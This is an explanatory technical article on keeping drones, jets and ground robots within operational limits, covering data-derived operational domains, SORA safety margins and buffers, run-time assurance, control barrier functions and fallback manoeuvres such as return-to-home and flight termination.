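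A single measurement can sometimes detect a damaged camera. Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for one of their flights. The blurred images had edge scores of at most 0.01, and the other images scored at least 0.1, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know how conditions combine. They might set sensible limits for wind and payload separately but miss that a heavily loaded drone struggles in moderate wind. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from records of past operation.

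Their method treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. It places a smooth bump over each point, with a height of 1 at the point itself and close to 0 far away. The bumps are wider where records lie close together and narrower where they are isolated. For new conditions *x*, the method combines the heights *α*ᵢ(*x*) of all the bumps into one score:

*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*))

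For example, if two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The conditions count as inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using held-back records, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar records in future. If they also have examples known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the bumps near those examples until the examples score low enough.

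The team tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODDs were already known, using 622,110 records for one and 385,925 for the other. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with a permitted false-exclusion rate of 10%, it recognized only 59% of the points inside one ODD and 46% of those inside the other. The 10% limit applies only to conditions like those in the records, and large parts of both ODDs were missing from the records. A machine using the derived ODD would therefore stop in many conditions it could handle.

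The method is much better than drawing the tightest convex shape around all the records, which also encloses any gaps between them. When the team removed a region of dangerously close encounters from the data, the convex shape wrongly included 55% of the test points in that region. The method wrongly included 4%, and 0.6% once it had examples from the region marked as outside.

The method's main limitation is that it finds where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If the inspection drone's operator had flown in strong gusts for years and avoided accidents by luck, the derived ODD would include those gusts. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a supplement to expert judgement. They have not tested how well it works with mislabelled records or when conditions change after development. Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) address safety more directly by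 searching for conditions in which a lane-change assistant meets its requirements, but this depends on the requirements covering the dangers.

### Missed exits and needless stops

A stricter threshold misses fewer exits but causes more needless stops. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real exits are rare. Suppose the hospital robot checks for crowding once a minute and the corridor is too crowded 1% of the time. Its monitor detects 95% of the crowded minutes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Over 10,000 minutes, the robot would stop correctly 95 times, miss 5 crowded minutes and stop needlessly 495 times.

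How much a false alarm matters depends on the consequences of stopping. A robot that pauses for a few seconds in a wide corridor loses little, so its threshold can be strict. For a drone, returning or landing can be risky. Failing to detect a person on a landing pad is immediately dangerous. Torens and colleagues point out that falsely detecting one becomes dangerous only when the aircraft can no longer wait or land elsewhere.

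Requiring two alarms in a row before the robot stops would cut needless stops to about 25 but raise missed crowded minutes from 5 to about 10. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they often aren't. If the robot mistakes a row of coats for a crowd, it will probably make the same mistake a minute later.

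## How far inside the line must a machine react?

Braking distance is only part of the margin a machine needs inside its boundary. The margin must also cover the distance it travels before the brakes take hold and any error in its position estimate:

margin = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* the delay before braking starts, *a* the deceleration and *e* the position error. Suppose the inspection drone flies at 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of up to 3 metres. The margin is 5 + 12.5 + 3 = 20.5 metres.

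In an example in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), a drone at the same speed needs 22.1 metres. EASA allows 7 metres for errors: 3 in the satellite position, 3 in how well the drone holds its place and 1 in the map. A pilot's reaction time of one second adds 10 metres, though an automatic geofence can justify a shorter time. Braking adds only 5.1 metres, because EASA's drone tilts 45 degrees to slow down, which gives a deceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

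The inspection drone's gentler braking corresponds to a tilt of about 22 degrees. Using that tilt in EASA's calculation increases the margin to 29.5 metres, so an operator who copied the example without checking the drone's braking would set the margin 7 metres too short. Another reason to redo the arithmetic is that a sample form in the same guidance gives 34.5 metres for a drone whose listed inputs add up to 19.6 metres.

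*How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA (also known as BAZL), uses the same calculation but also gives a rule of thumb of ten seconds of flight at cruising speed, which is 100 metres for this drone.

### Speed, wind and a small site

The table applies the first formula to a square site 200 metres across, with the margin along all four sides. Only the speed changes.

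| Speed (m/s) | Reaction (m) | Braking (m) | Error (m) | Margin (m) | Share of site left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3 | 8.6 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 3 | 20.5 | 63% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 3 | 38.6 | 38% |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 3 | 63 | 14% |

A tailwind can increase a drone's braking distance, just as flying faster does. The braking formula in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) uses ground speed rather than airspeed. A drone with an airspeed of 10 metres per second and a tailwind of 5 metres per second has a ground speed of 15 metres per second and needs 38.6 metres to stop.

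An autopilot that holds a steady ground speed avoids that increase, but the wind still pushes the drone towards the boundary as it slows. If the wind cuts the average deceleration from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance at 10 metres per second rises from 12.5 to 16.7 metres.

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so it has to turn round. In EASA's example, a drone flying at 30 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees needs 195.9 metres to do this. With that margin on every side, the 200-metre site would have no room for it to fly.

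### The layers of SORA

The margin so far assumes that the drone still responds to commands. SORA, the risk assessment method that many European operators use, adds space for a drone that doesn't. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, published version 2.5 in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). It divides the space into four layers:

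| Layer | Location | What it means if the drone is there | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Where the operator plans to fly | Normal operation | Standard procedures |
| Contingency volume | Around the flight geography | Abnormal, but still under control | Contingency procedures, such as turning back |
| Ground risk buffer | On the ground around the contingency volume | Loss of control | Emergency procedures, such as flight termination |
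| Adjacent area | On the ground beyond the buffer | A flyaway that containment failed to stop | Emergency response plan, such as calling the emergency services |

The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. EASA's 22.1 metres is the width of the contingency volume, so the drone may start braking when it leaves the flight geography but should stop before it leaves the operational volume.

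*DesCert* (2022) gives an example of a contingency procedure. If wind carries a drone too close to its maximum range or past it, the software tries to bring the drone back inside a safety margin within five seconds. If it succeeds, the mission continues. Otherwise, the drone lands and reports its location.

A drone can also lose control without crossing any line. If its motors fail in the middle of the flight geography, the crew can start the emergency procedures at once.

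Regulators differ slightly on how late the crew can activate emergency procedures. EASA says the crew should activate them as soon as the drone reaches the edge of the operational volume. *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, requires activation before the drone crosses the edge. The British wording implies another small margin. If the termination system takes half a second to act, a drone moving at 10 metres per second needs a trigger at least 5 metres inside the edge.

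### Fitting the layers into the site

An operator can plan outwards from the area it wants to inspect or inwards from the land it controls. Planning outwards may put the ground risk buffer over neighbours' property. SORA permits this, but the operator must then base the risk assessment on the most densely populated part of the footprint, including the buffer.

If the operator instead relies on keeping unauthorized people off the ground below, every layer except the adjacent area must fit inside the controlled land. FOCA gives the example of a drone 1.5 metres across that flies at 10 metres per second and up to 80 metres high. The drone needs a buffer of 44.3 metres and a contingency volume of 22.1 metres on each side. On the 200-metre site, that would leave a square 67 metres across for planned flight, or 11% of the land.

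Flying lower and more slowly recovers much of the space. Under EASA's formulas, the same drone flying at 5 metres per second and no higher than 30 metres needs about 27.5 metres for both layers, which leaves 53% of the site. The inspection would take longer, and the drone might need more battery changes.

A tether is another solution. *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (2023) describes an authorized operation with a 30-metre tether and a 5-metre buffer. The team closed the buffer with barricades and posted observers on the ground and on a roof. The tether replaces most of the braking calculation, but it would poorly suit an inspection drone that has to weave between pipes.

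### How often may a drone get out?

The required strength of containment depends partly on what surrounds the site. For a drone up to 1 metre across in the lowest two of SORA's six assurance levels, a gathering of at least 40,000 people within a kilometre raises the requirement from low to medium. A gathering of more than 400,000 raises it to high. A flight near a large stadium may therefore need stronger containment on match days than on other days.

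The UK CAA's *COR*, the containment part of the British rules, sets these limits on the probability of leaving the operational volume:

- Low and medium containment require a probability below 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
- High containment requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour.

For an operator that flies 500 hours a year, these limits allow one exit every two years and one every twenty years. FOCA assumes that an off-the-shelf drone fails once in 100 flight hours unless the operator has better data. At that rate, the drone meets the stricter limit only if no more than one failure in 100 carries it out of its operational volume.

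Low and medium containment share the same probability limit, but medium also requires that no single failure take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. An operator can meet this requirement with a tether or with a flight termination system that works independently of the autopilot, as NASA's Safeguard does. At every level, the flight must end immediately if the drone leaves the operational volume. This is a last resort, and it can itself endanger people below.

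For low and medium containment, applicants can show that no "probable" single failure would take the drone out of its operational volume, instead of proving the probabilities, which could take thousands of flight hours. A probable failure is one the CAA would expect at least once in the drone's working life. High containment extends the test to failures that are unlikely in any one drone but would probably occur several times across a fleet.

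These requirements come from the UK CAA's *Official Record Series 9, Decision No. 46* (2025), which took effect on 4 July 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, a later revision lets operators declare that they meet the low containment requirements. That reduces paperwork for low-risk flights but makes the limit depend more on how carefully operators assess their own drones.

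### A 120-metre ceiling

Under the basic British 1:1 rule, the ground risk buffer must be as wide as the operational volume is high. If the top of the inspection drone's operational volume is 120 metres above the ground, the buffer must be 120 metres wide.

The 120-metre ceiling must include the contingency volume. If it were only the top of the flight geography, EASA's formula would add about 35 metres for altitude error, reaction time and the climb as the drone stops, and the buffer would have to be about 155 metres wide.

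SORA extends the adjacent area outward by the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a maximum speed of 20 metres per second would fly 3.6 kilometres in that time, so the minimum applies. Even around a small site, the adjacent area then covers nearly 80 square kilometres. Because a flyaway drone could go in any direction, SORA uses the average population density of this area, not the highest.

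The 1:1 rule is simple, but it doesn't always make the buffer wide enough. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 120 metres while flying at 20 metres per second lands about 99 metres ahead, within the 120-metre buffer. At 30 metres and 15 metres per second, it lands about 37 metres ahead, but the buffer is only 30 metres wide. A low, fast flight therefore needs a ballistic calculation of how far the drone travels forward as it falls.

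The CAA warns that the rule may also be inadequate for fixed-wing drones and drones with parachutes. A parachute softens the impact but gives the wind more time to move the drone. If the inspection drone's parachute opens after one second and lowers it at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone can travel 212 metres from the point of release. In EASA's example, a fixed-wing drone whose engine is cut at a height of about 150 metres could glide for almost 3 kilometres. If its control surfaces also lock in a position that prevents gliding, the buffer shrinks to 151 metres.

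### What the layers leave out

SORA measures the risk of killing people on the ground or in other aircraft. JARUS excludes privacy, environmental and financial harm, and EASA also excludes security and liability. Regulators may consider such harms separately.

A margin based on braking distance does not by itself ensure privacy, since a drone 20.5 metres inside the boundary can still film a neighbour's garden. Whether the garden is in view depends on the camera's lens, height and direction, so keeping it out of the picture may require a separate limit on where the camera can point.

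SORA also leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, which matters for a drone that flies above tanks and pipes. A crash well inside the operational volume might rupture a pipe even if it kills nobody. The operator may therefore need keep-out regions around the tanks and pipes, with their own margins.

### Ground robots

The margin formula also applies to the hospital robot. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a position error of 0.1 metres, the robot needs a margin of 1.1 metres. If it kept that distance from the doors on both sides of a corridor 2 metres wide, it would have no room to drive.

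But the robot usually moves along the corridor rather than towards the doors. If its software uses only its speed towards each doorway, the robot can pass close to a bedroom and slow down only when it turns towards it. EASA's formula uses the drone's maximum operating speed regardless of direction, which makes sense if a fault could turn the aircraft. A robot that relies on the smaller margin would need to detect a steering fault quickly, or drive slowly enough to stop after one. At 0.3 metres per second, the full margin is only 0.3 metres.

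The first two SORA layers also have close equivalents indoors. A robot could have a planned lane, with a strip on either side where it must slow down and return to the lane. The ground risk buffer is less useful, because a robot on a level floor doesn't fall or glide when it loses power. A robot may still need this buffer at the top of a ramp or staircase.

The main difference is what counts as a failure. SORA's buffer makes it tolerable for a drone to cross the line, provided that it comes down where the risk to people is low enough. When the line is the door to a patient's bedroom, the robot's entry is itself the harm. Stopping immediately, the counterpart of ending a flight, could prolong that harm by leaving the robot in the doorway or beside the bed.

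## How can software hold a machine inside the line?

A margin works only if something makes the machine brake on reaching it. The inspection drone's flight-planning software is a poor choice for that job because it may contain a learned model and may change with every update, and its developers can't test every command it might send. Run-time assurance leaves this software in charge of the inspection but passes its commands through a smaller program that engineers can check thoroughly.

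*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual parts of a run time assurance system. The main controller, which may be a pilot, a neural network or ordinary flight software, proposes a command. A monitor checks whether the machine could still stay safe after carrying it out. If not, the safety software changes the command or replaces it with a backup action, such as braking to a hover. Because safety depends on the monitor and the backup, engineers don't have to prove the machine safe again each time the main controller is updated.

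In May 2016, a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, recovered an F-16 over Arizona after its student pilot passed out in a turn. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the main controller was a person, and the backup was a single fixed manoeuvre that pilots already knew from training.

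The monitor must check speed as well as position. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Similarly, the inspection drone will cross the boundary if it is 10 metres away and flying towards it at 10 metres per second, because it needs 12.5 metres to brake. The safe set consists of the combinations of position and speed from which the drone can still stay inside, so it is smaller than the permitted area.

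### Switching and correcting

The simplest design, known as the Simplex architecture, passes on the main controller's commands unchanged until the next one would take the drone out of the safe set, and then switches fully to the backup. The inspection drone would fly at normal speed until the last possible moment and then brake as hard as it could.

Switching between controllers can cause chatter, in which the drone brakes, the main controller regains control and heads for the boundary again, and the backup cuts in a moment later. This wears out the actuators and could blur the inspection photographs. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the drone meets a separate condition for release, much as the wind monitor uses two thresholds.

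A safety filter can instead make the smallest correction that keeps the drone safe. If the main controller commands slightly too much acceleration towards the fence, the filter removes the excess and leaves the rest of the command unchanged. The filter needs a rule that separates allowed commands from forbidden ones well before the drone reaches the edge, and a control barrier function can supply it.

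### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, *h*, turns the machine's state into a single number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. Even if *h* always falls at the fastest permitted rate, it follows the curve *h*₀e^(−*αt*), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

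Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one nearest to what the main controller requested. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, write this as an optimization problem:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *u*₀ is the requested command and *u* is the command the drone receives, which must be within the drone's physical limits. Small computers can solve such problems quickly. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that ran 250 times a second on board a quadrotor and steered it around cylinders representing trees and barrels. But the quadrotor got its position from an indoor motion-capture system, which an inspection drone would not have.

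### The inspection drone in one dimension

Suppose the inspection drone flies straight at the boundary. Let *d* be its distance from the line after subtracting the allowances for delay and position error, *v* its speed towards the line, and *a* its maximum deceleration. A natural choice for the barrier function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

which is the distance that would be left over if the drone braked fully now. If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the line, *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and the braking distance grows at the rate *vu*/*a*. The barrier condition becomes

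−*v* − *vu*/*a* ≥ −*αh*

which rearranges to

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

The table shows the result for *a* = 4 metres per second squared, *v* = 10 metres per second and *α* = 0.5 per second.

| Distance *d* (m) | *h* (m) | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27.5 | Accelerating at up to 1.5 m/s² |
| 32.5 | 20 | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
| 30 | 17.5 | Braking at 0.5 m/s² or more |
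| 20 | 7.5 | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 12.5 | 0 | Braking at the full 4 m/s² |

If the main controller commands the drone to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared when *d* is 30 metres, the filter makes it brake at 0.5 instead. If the main controller commands it to brake at 2, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Every row is for a drone still flying at 10 metres per second. If the filter had been acting from further out, the drone would already be slower and would not have to brake as hard.

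At this speed, the allowances for delay and position error total 8 metres, so the drone is 38 metres from the actual boundary when *d* is 30. When *d* is 12.5, it is 20.5 metres away, which is the margin worked out earlier.

The value of *α* determines how early the filter intervenes. The filter prevents the drone from accelerating once *d* falls to 32.5 metres with *α* = 0.5, or 17.5 metres with *α* = 2. A larger value leaves more of the site for normal flight but requires harder braking near the edge. A switch would not act until 12.5 metres, so the "smallest correction" can begin well before that. It is the smallest change that meets the condition at that moment, but it may not minimize interference over a whole flight.

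People may turn off a protection system that intervenes too early. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers considered a recovery acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still prevent a crash. They based this limit on when test pilots felt they had to pull up.

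In the one-dimensional example, full braking satisfies the condition as long as *h* is zero or more. The guarantee holds because the filter then always has at least one allowed command. But if a gust pushes the drone to *d* = 10 at the same speed, *h* is −2.5 and the condition requires braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the drone can do.

### An aeroplane that cannot stop

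Choosing *h* is harder for a fixed-wing aircraft. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, tried several versions of *h* in simulation. The first combined the aircraft's distance from the geofence with its velocity. It let the filter change the aircraft's acceleration and pitch but not its roll, and an aeroplane has to roll to turn. So at a vertical fence, the filter commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air.

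That command kept the simulated aircraft on the right side of the line, so the mathematics was correct, but no real aeroplane could follow it. With a second version, which included the turning rate, the simulated aircraft avoided another plane and turned to fly parallel to the geofence. Molnar and colleagues also tried this version on a detailed model of a modified F-16, but they tested only collision avoidance, not the geofence.

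### Blending in a backup

The racing drone in the 2022 study did not solve an optimization problem in flight, because its 10-gram microcontroller was too slow for the version it would have needed. Its software mixed the pilot's command with a backup command instead:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The backup's share, *λ*, is close to 0 far from the edge of the safe set and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge. To find out how close the edge is, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the drone's current state. It checks how near the drone would come to the barrier and whether the drone would end up almost stationary. The simulated manoeuvre uses only commands the drone can carry out, so the method accounts for actuator limits.

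In an outdoor test, the pilot flew at a virtual barrier at 104 kilometres per hour. The drone began braking 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short, although the pilot kept trying to push it through. It decelerated at an average of about 31 metres per second squared. The inspection drone, which can manage only about 4, would need about 104 metres to stop from the same speed. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 kilometres per hour before the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

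*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a similar filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a test pilot at the controls. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, the team completed 14 tests over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, and the filter could adjust the jet's roll rate and its load factor, the g-force the pilot feels.

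In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the jet banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. For roughly the next half-minute, the pilot tried to roll the jet across the fence, but the backup had almost complete control and the jet stayed inside. In a later ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to violate a geofence, an altitude floor and a load limit together. The jet crossed neither the fence nor the floor.

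The jet exceeded the load limit of 4 *g* by fractions of a *g* because the filter limited only the load it commanded, and the jet slightly overshot that command. In another test, the jet bobbed near an altitude limit as the pilot and the backup countered each other's commands. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also intervened further from the altitude floor than necessary, and it did not control airspeed, which fell rapidly in some tests.

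In one test, the fence nearly conflicted with the 4 *g* limit. The jet banked to 75 degrees to stay inside the fence, and a level turn at that angle requires about 3.9 *g*, so it could hardly have turned more tightly.

These flights are good evidence that a filter can stop a jet from crossing a geofence when the pilot is trying to cross it, even while enforcing other limits. They are weaker evidence about how the filter handles wind, which its model of the jet left out, and 14 tests are too few to establish a failure rate. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that turns this kind of research into robot safety software.

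### Smoothness near the edge

Researchers disagree about which method gives the smoothest control. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an optimization-based filter avoids the chatter caused by switching. But in the racing-drone study's simulated pendulum test, such a filter began to oscillate when tuned to allow a fast approach to the edge, while the blending filter did not. The F-16's blending filter, however, did produce oscillations. Tuning and how aggressive the main controller is may matter as much as the choice of method.

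An active filter can also change how the machine handles. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within its limits but significantly altered the response the original controller was designed to give.

An advantage of optimization over blending is that it can restrict the inspection drone's movement towards the fence while still letting it fly quickly along the fence, past the last row of tanks. Blending weakens all the main controller's commands near the edge, including the harmless ones.

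### When the real machine differs from the model

All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that they become invalid if the real machine differs significantly from it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a difference can matter for a wheeled robot designed for tasks such as delivering parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement.

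Their software predicted where the main controller's next command would take the robot, and switched to a backup controller if the robot might not be able to recover from there. The team first ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations of motion as the safety proof, and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. Predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep every deviation below 1 metre.

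On the real robot, the same setting allowed a deviation of more than 11 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the actuators. Looking further ahead made up for this:

| Look-ahead (seconds) | Largest deviation of the real robot (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 |

With the look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds, the software supervised a neural network trained on recordings of human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the backup took over about once per run. The team found this value by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it. The robot might need a different value on another floor or with a heavier load.

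Even the best result in the table would be poor in a hospital. If a delivery robot half a metre wide strayed 0.68 metres from the middle of a 2-metre corridor, its side would be 7 centimetres from the wall, or from an open bedroom door.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching partly because an optimization-based filter may fail to find an answer in time. Their check took at most 4.13 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control cycle. They did not run an optimization-based filter on the same robot, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

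### Wind, position and weak motors

Wind can make the inspection drone's model wrong in the same way. If it reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example, a drone that starts braking at *d* = 12.5 uses 4.2 of the 8 metres set aside for delay and position error. Engineers could put the lower deceleration into the formula, but the drone would then slow unnecessarily early on calm days.

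The software could also estimate the wind during flight. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a quadrotor filter that compares the drone's recent motion with 250,000 possible combinations of horizontal force and adapts to the best match. In one experiment, it kept the quadrotor clear of an obstacle while a payload swung below it on a rope. The forces in these combinations were at most 0.2 newtons along each axis, so a much stronger wind would have had no good match.

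An error in position is harder to correct, because the filter calculates *h* from the same wrong position. If satellite positioning places the drone 10 metres further inside the site than it is, the error exceeds the 3-metre allowance, and every command may satisfy the barrier condition while the drone flies over the neighbour's land. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing or implausible sensor data. In the F-16's ground-collision system, a failure in a supporting subsystem blocks the automatic recovery, because a jet with faulty navigation data might roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Switching off a geofence filter would leave the drone unprotected, which is another reason to have independent flight termination.

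A filter that was correct at take-off can also fail if the motors are too weak to carry out its commands. Molnar and colleagues did not include limits on the aircraft's controls in their formula. They explain that engineers could cap the commands or relax the barrier condition when the aircraft cannot comply, but either change would lose the formal guarantee.

### When no command is allowed

Sometimes each of two limits can be satisfied, but not both at once. Suppose the inspection drone must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more to stay inside the boundary ahead, but at no more than 1 to avoid a crane arm swinging in behind it. The optimization problem then has no solution.

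The F-16 filter reduces this risk by combining all the limits into one function, which takes the value of whichever limit is closest to being broken. It then checks a single backup manoeuvre, the level turn, against that function. If the turn respects the fence and the altitude limits, the jet has a way out. This works only while such a manoeuvre is still available. Molnar and colleagues combine limits in a similar way, but note that the general conditions for the result to be a valid barrier function are still an open problem.

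Another approach is to give each limit its own module and deal with the most urgent danger first. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. Such a system might avoid the ground first and breach the geofence as a result. That choice is easy if an empty field lies beyond the line, but much harder if there is a crowd or a busy runway. The operator and the designers therefore need to decide before the flight which limits the drone may break to avoid something worse.

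## What should a machine do when it cannot continue within its limits?

A machine is less likely to have to choose which limit to break if it gives up its task early, while it still has several options. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Fallback | What it needs | Typical failure | When it beats the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Working brakes or motors | Speed wasn't the problem | Grip or visibility is worse but still usable |
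| Stop or hover | For a drone, a position estimate and power | The battery runs down, or the machine blocks a passage | The problem will probably pass in seconds |
| Turn back | A position estimate and a clear route behind | Someone has closed a door on the way back | The danger lies ahead |
| Go to a prepared safe point | Position, power and a stored route | Another machine is already there | The problem will last, but the machine still works |
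| Hand over to a person | A link and an attentive human | Nobody answers in time | The machine works but can't interpret the scene |
| Land or park | A clear surface within reach | The machine stops in somebody's way | Power or position is failing |
| Terminate the flight | A cut-off independent of the autopilot | The aircraft falls on somebody | The drone no longer responds and is about to escape |

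The open-source drone autopilot PX4 combines several of these. After most failures, it holds position by default for a set time so the user can notice and override the next step, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. If one failure triggers a return and another triggers a landing, PX4 takes the more severe action and lands. That rule is simple, but the more severe action isn't always safer. If the inspection drone is above a rack of hot pipes, flying home would be safer than landing.

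Termination comes last partly because it is irreversible. *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, in the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, warns that an aircraft cannot recover once termination has started. A false alarm that sends the drone home wastes a few minutes, but one that cuts its motors destroys the drone and may injure someone.

A machine that hands over to a person only has to wait, but the event that left it unable to continue may also cut its link or keep the person busy elsewhere. The machine therefore needs a time limit on waiting and a fallback action for when the time runs out.

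### Which stops count as minimal risk?

For road vehicles, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as the action that leads to a minimal risk condition. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lines, and in a shoulder stop it moves out of traffic. The vehicle should stop in the safest way it can, which may not be the quickest. It may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for instance by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself. A temporary stop within the operational design domain doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The standard does not cover the decision to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers.

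A minimal risk condition does not have to carry the lowest possible risk, and the term can cover a stop on a wide shoulder or in a busy lane. Bryant Walker Smith, who called the definition circular in a Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary, proposes splitting it in two. The "attainable" condition is the best stop the system can manage with whatever faults it has. The "expected" condition is the stop it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring the automated system's own limits.

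If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the expected and attainable conditions are both a stop in the lane, since no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system may be unable to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed even though it stopped in the best place it could reach. Smith concedes that the line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

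Smith also proposed ranking the possible stops, from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of an emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies too, because systems can degrade in many ways. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) has a simple two-level version, in which the vehicle should park outside the traffic if it can and otherwise make a controlled stop in its path. Reasons for stopping in the path include a broken axle, a flooded road, and traffic so slow that backup power would run out before the car reached the side. The consortium asked standards bodies to define when a vehicle should give up on parking.

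A ranked list makes it possible to judge a stop against the options that were still available. But even with a ranked list, the concept still rests on an assumption that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies, that less motion means less risk. A hovering drone and a car that stops in front of an ambulance are both exceptions.

### When the fallback breaks a boundary

Suppose the inspection drone is 150 metres from its take-off point, with the chimney's keep-out region halfway between. If it loses its radio link and flies straight home, it will enter the region. If the region has a radius of 20 metres and the drone keeps 10 metres clear of it, the shortest route home is about 162 metres. That is only 12 metres longer than the direct route, but the software has to plan the detour.

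PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes a route planner in version 1.20 of the autopilot. During flight, the planner keeps recalculating the shortest horizontal route home that stays inside keep-in regions and outside keep-out regions. If the drone is already outside its limits when the return starts, it first flies to the last recorded point where it was inside them.

The planner can fail to find a route if the fence has too many corners, if the destination lies in a keep-out region, or if the safety margins close off a gap between two regions. The drone then flies straight to its destination. The autopilot doesn't check for closed gaps when the operator loads the fence, so the operator may learn of the problem only during an emergency. If the operator has also set the autopilot to terminate the flight at any breach, a lost radio link can result in the drone falling beside the chimney.

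An operator can avoid some of this by preparing the return route in advance. ArduPilot's *Using DO_RETURN_PATH_START Mission Command* explains how to mark part of a planned mission as the way back. The aircraft rejoins that path at the closest point instead of cutting across a fence or through a tree.

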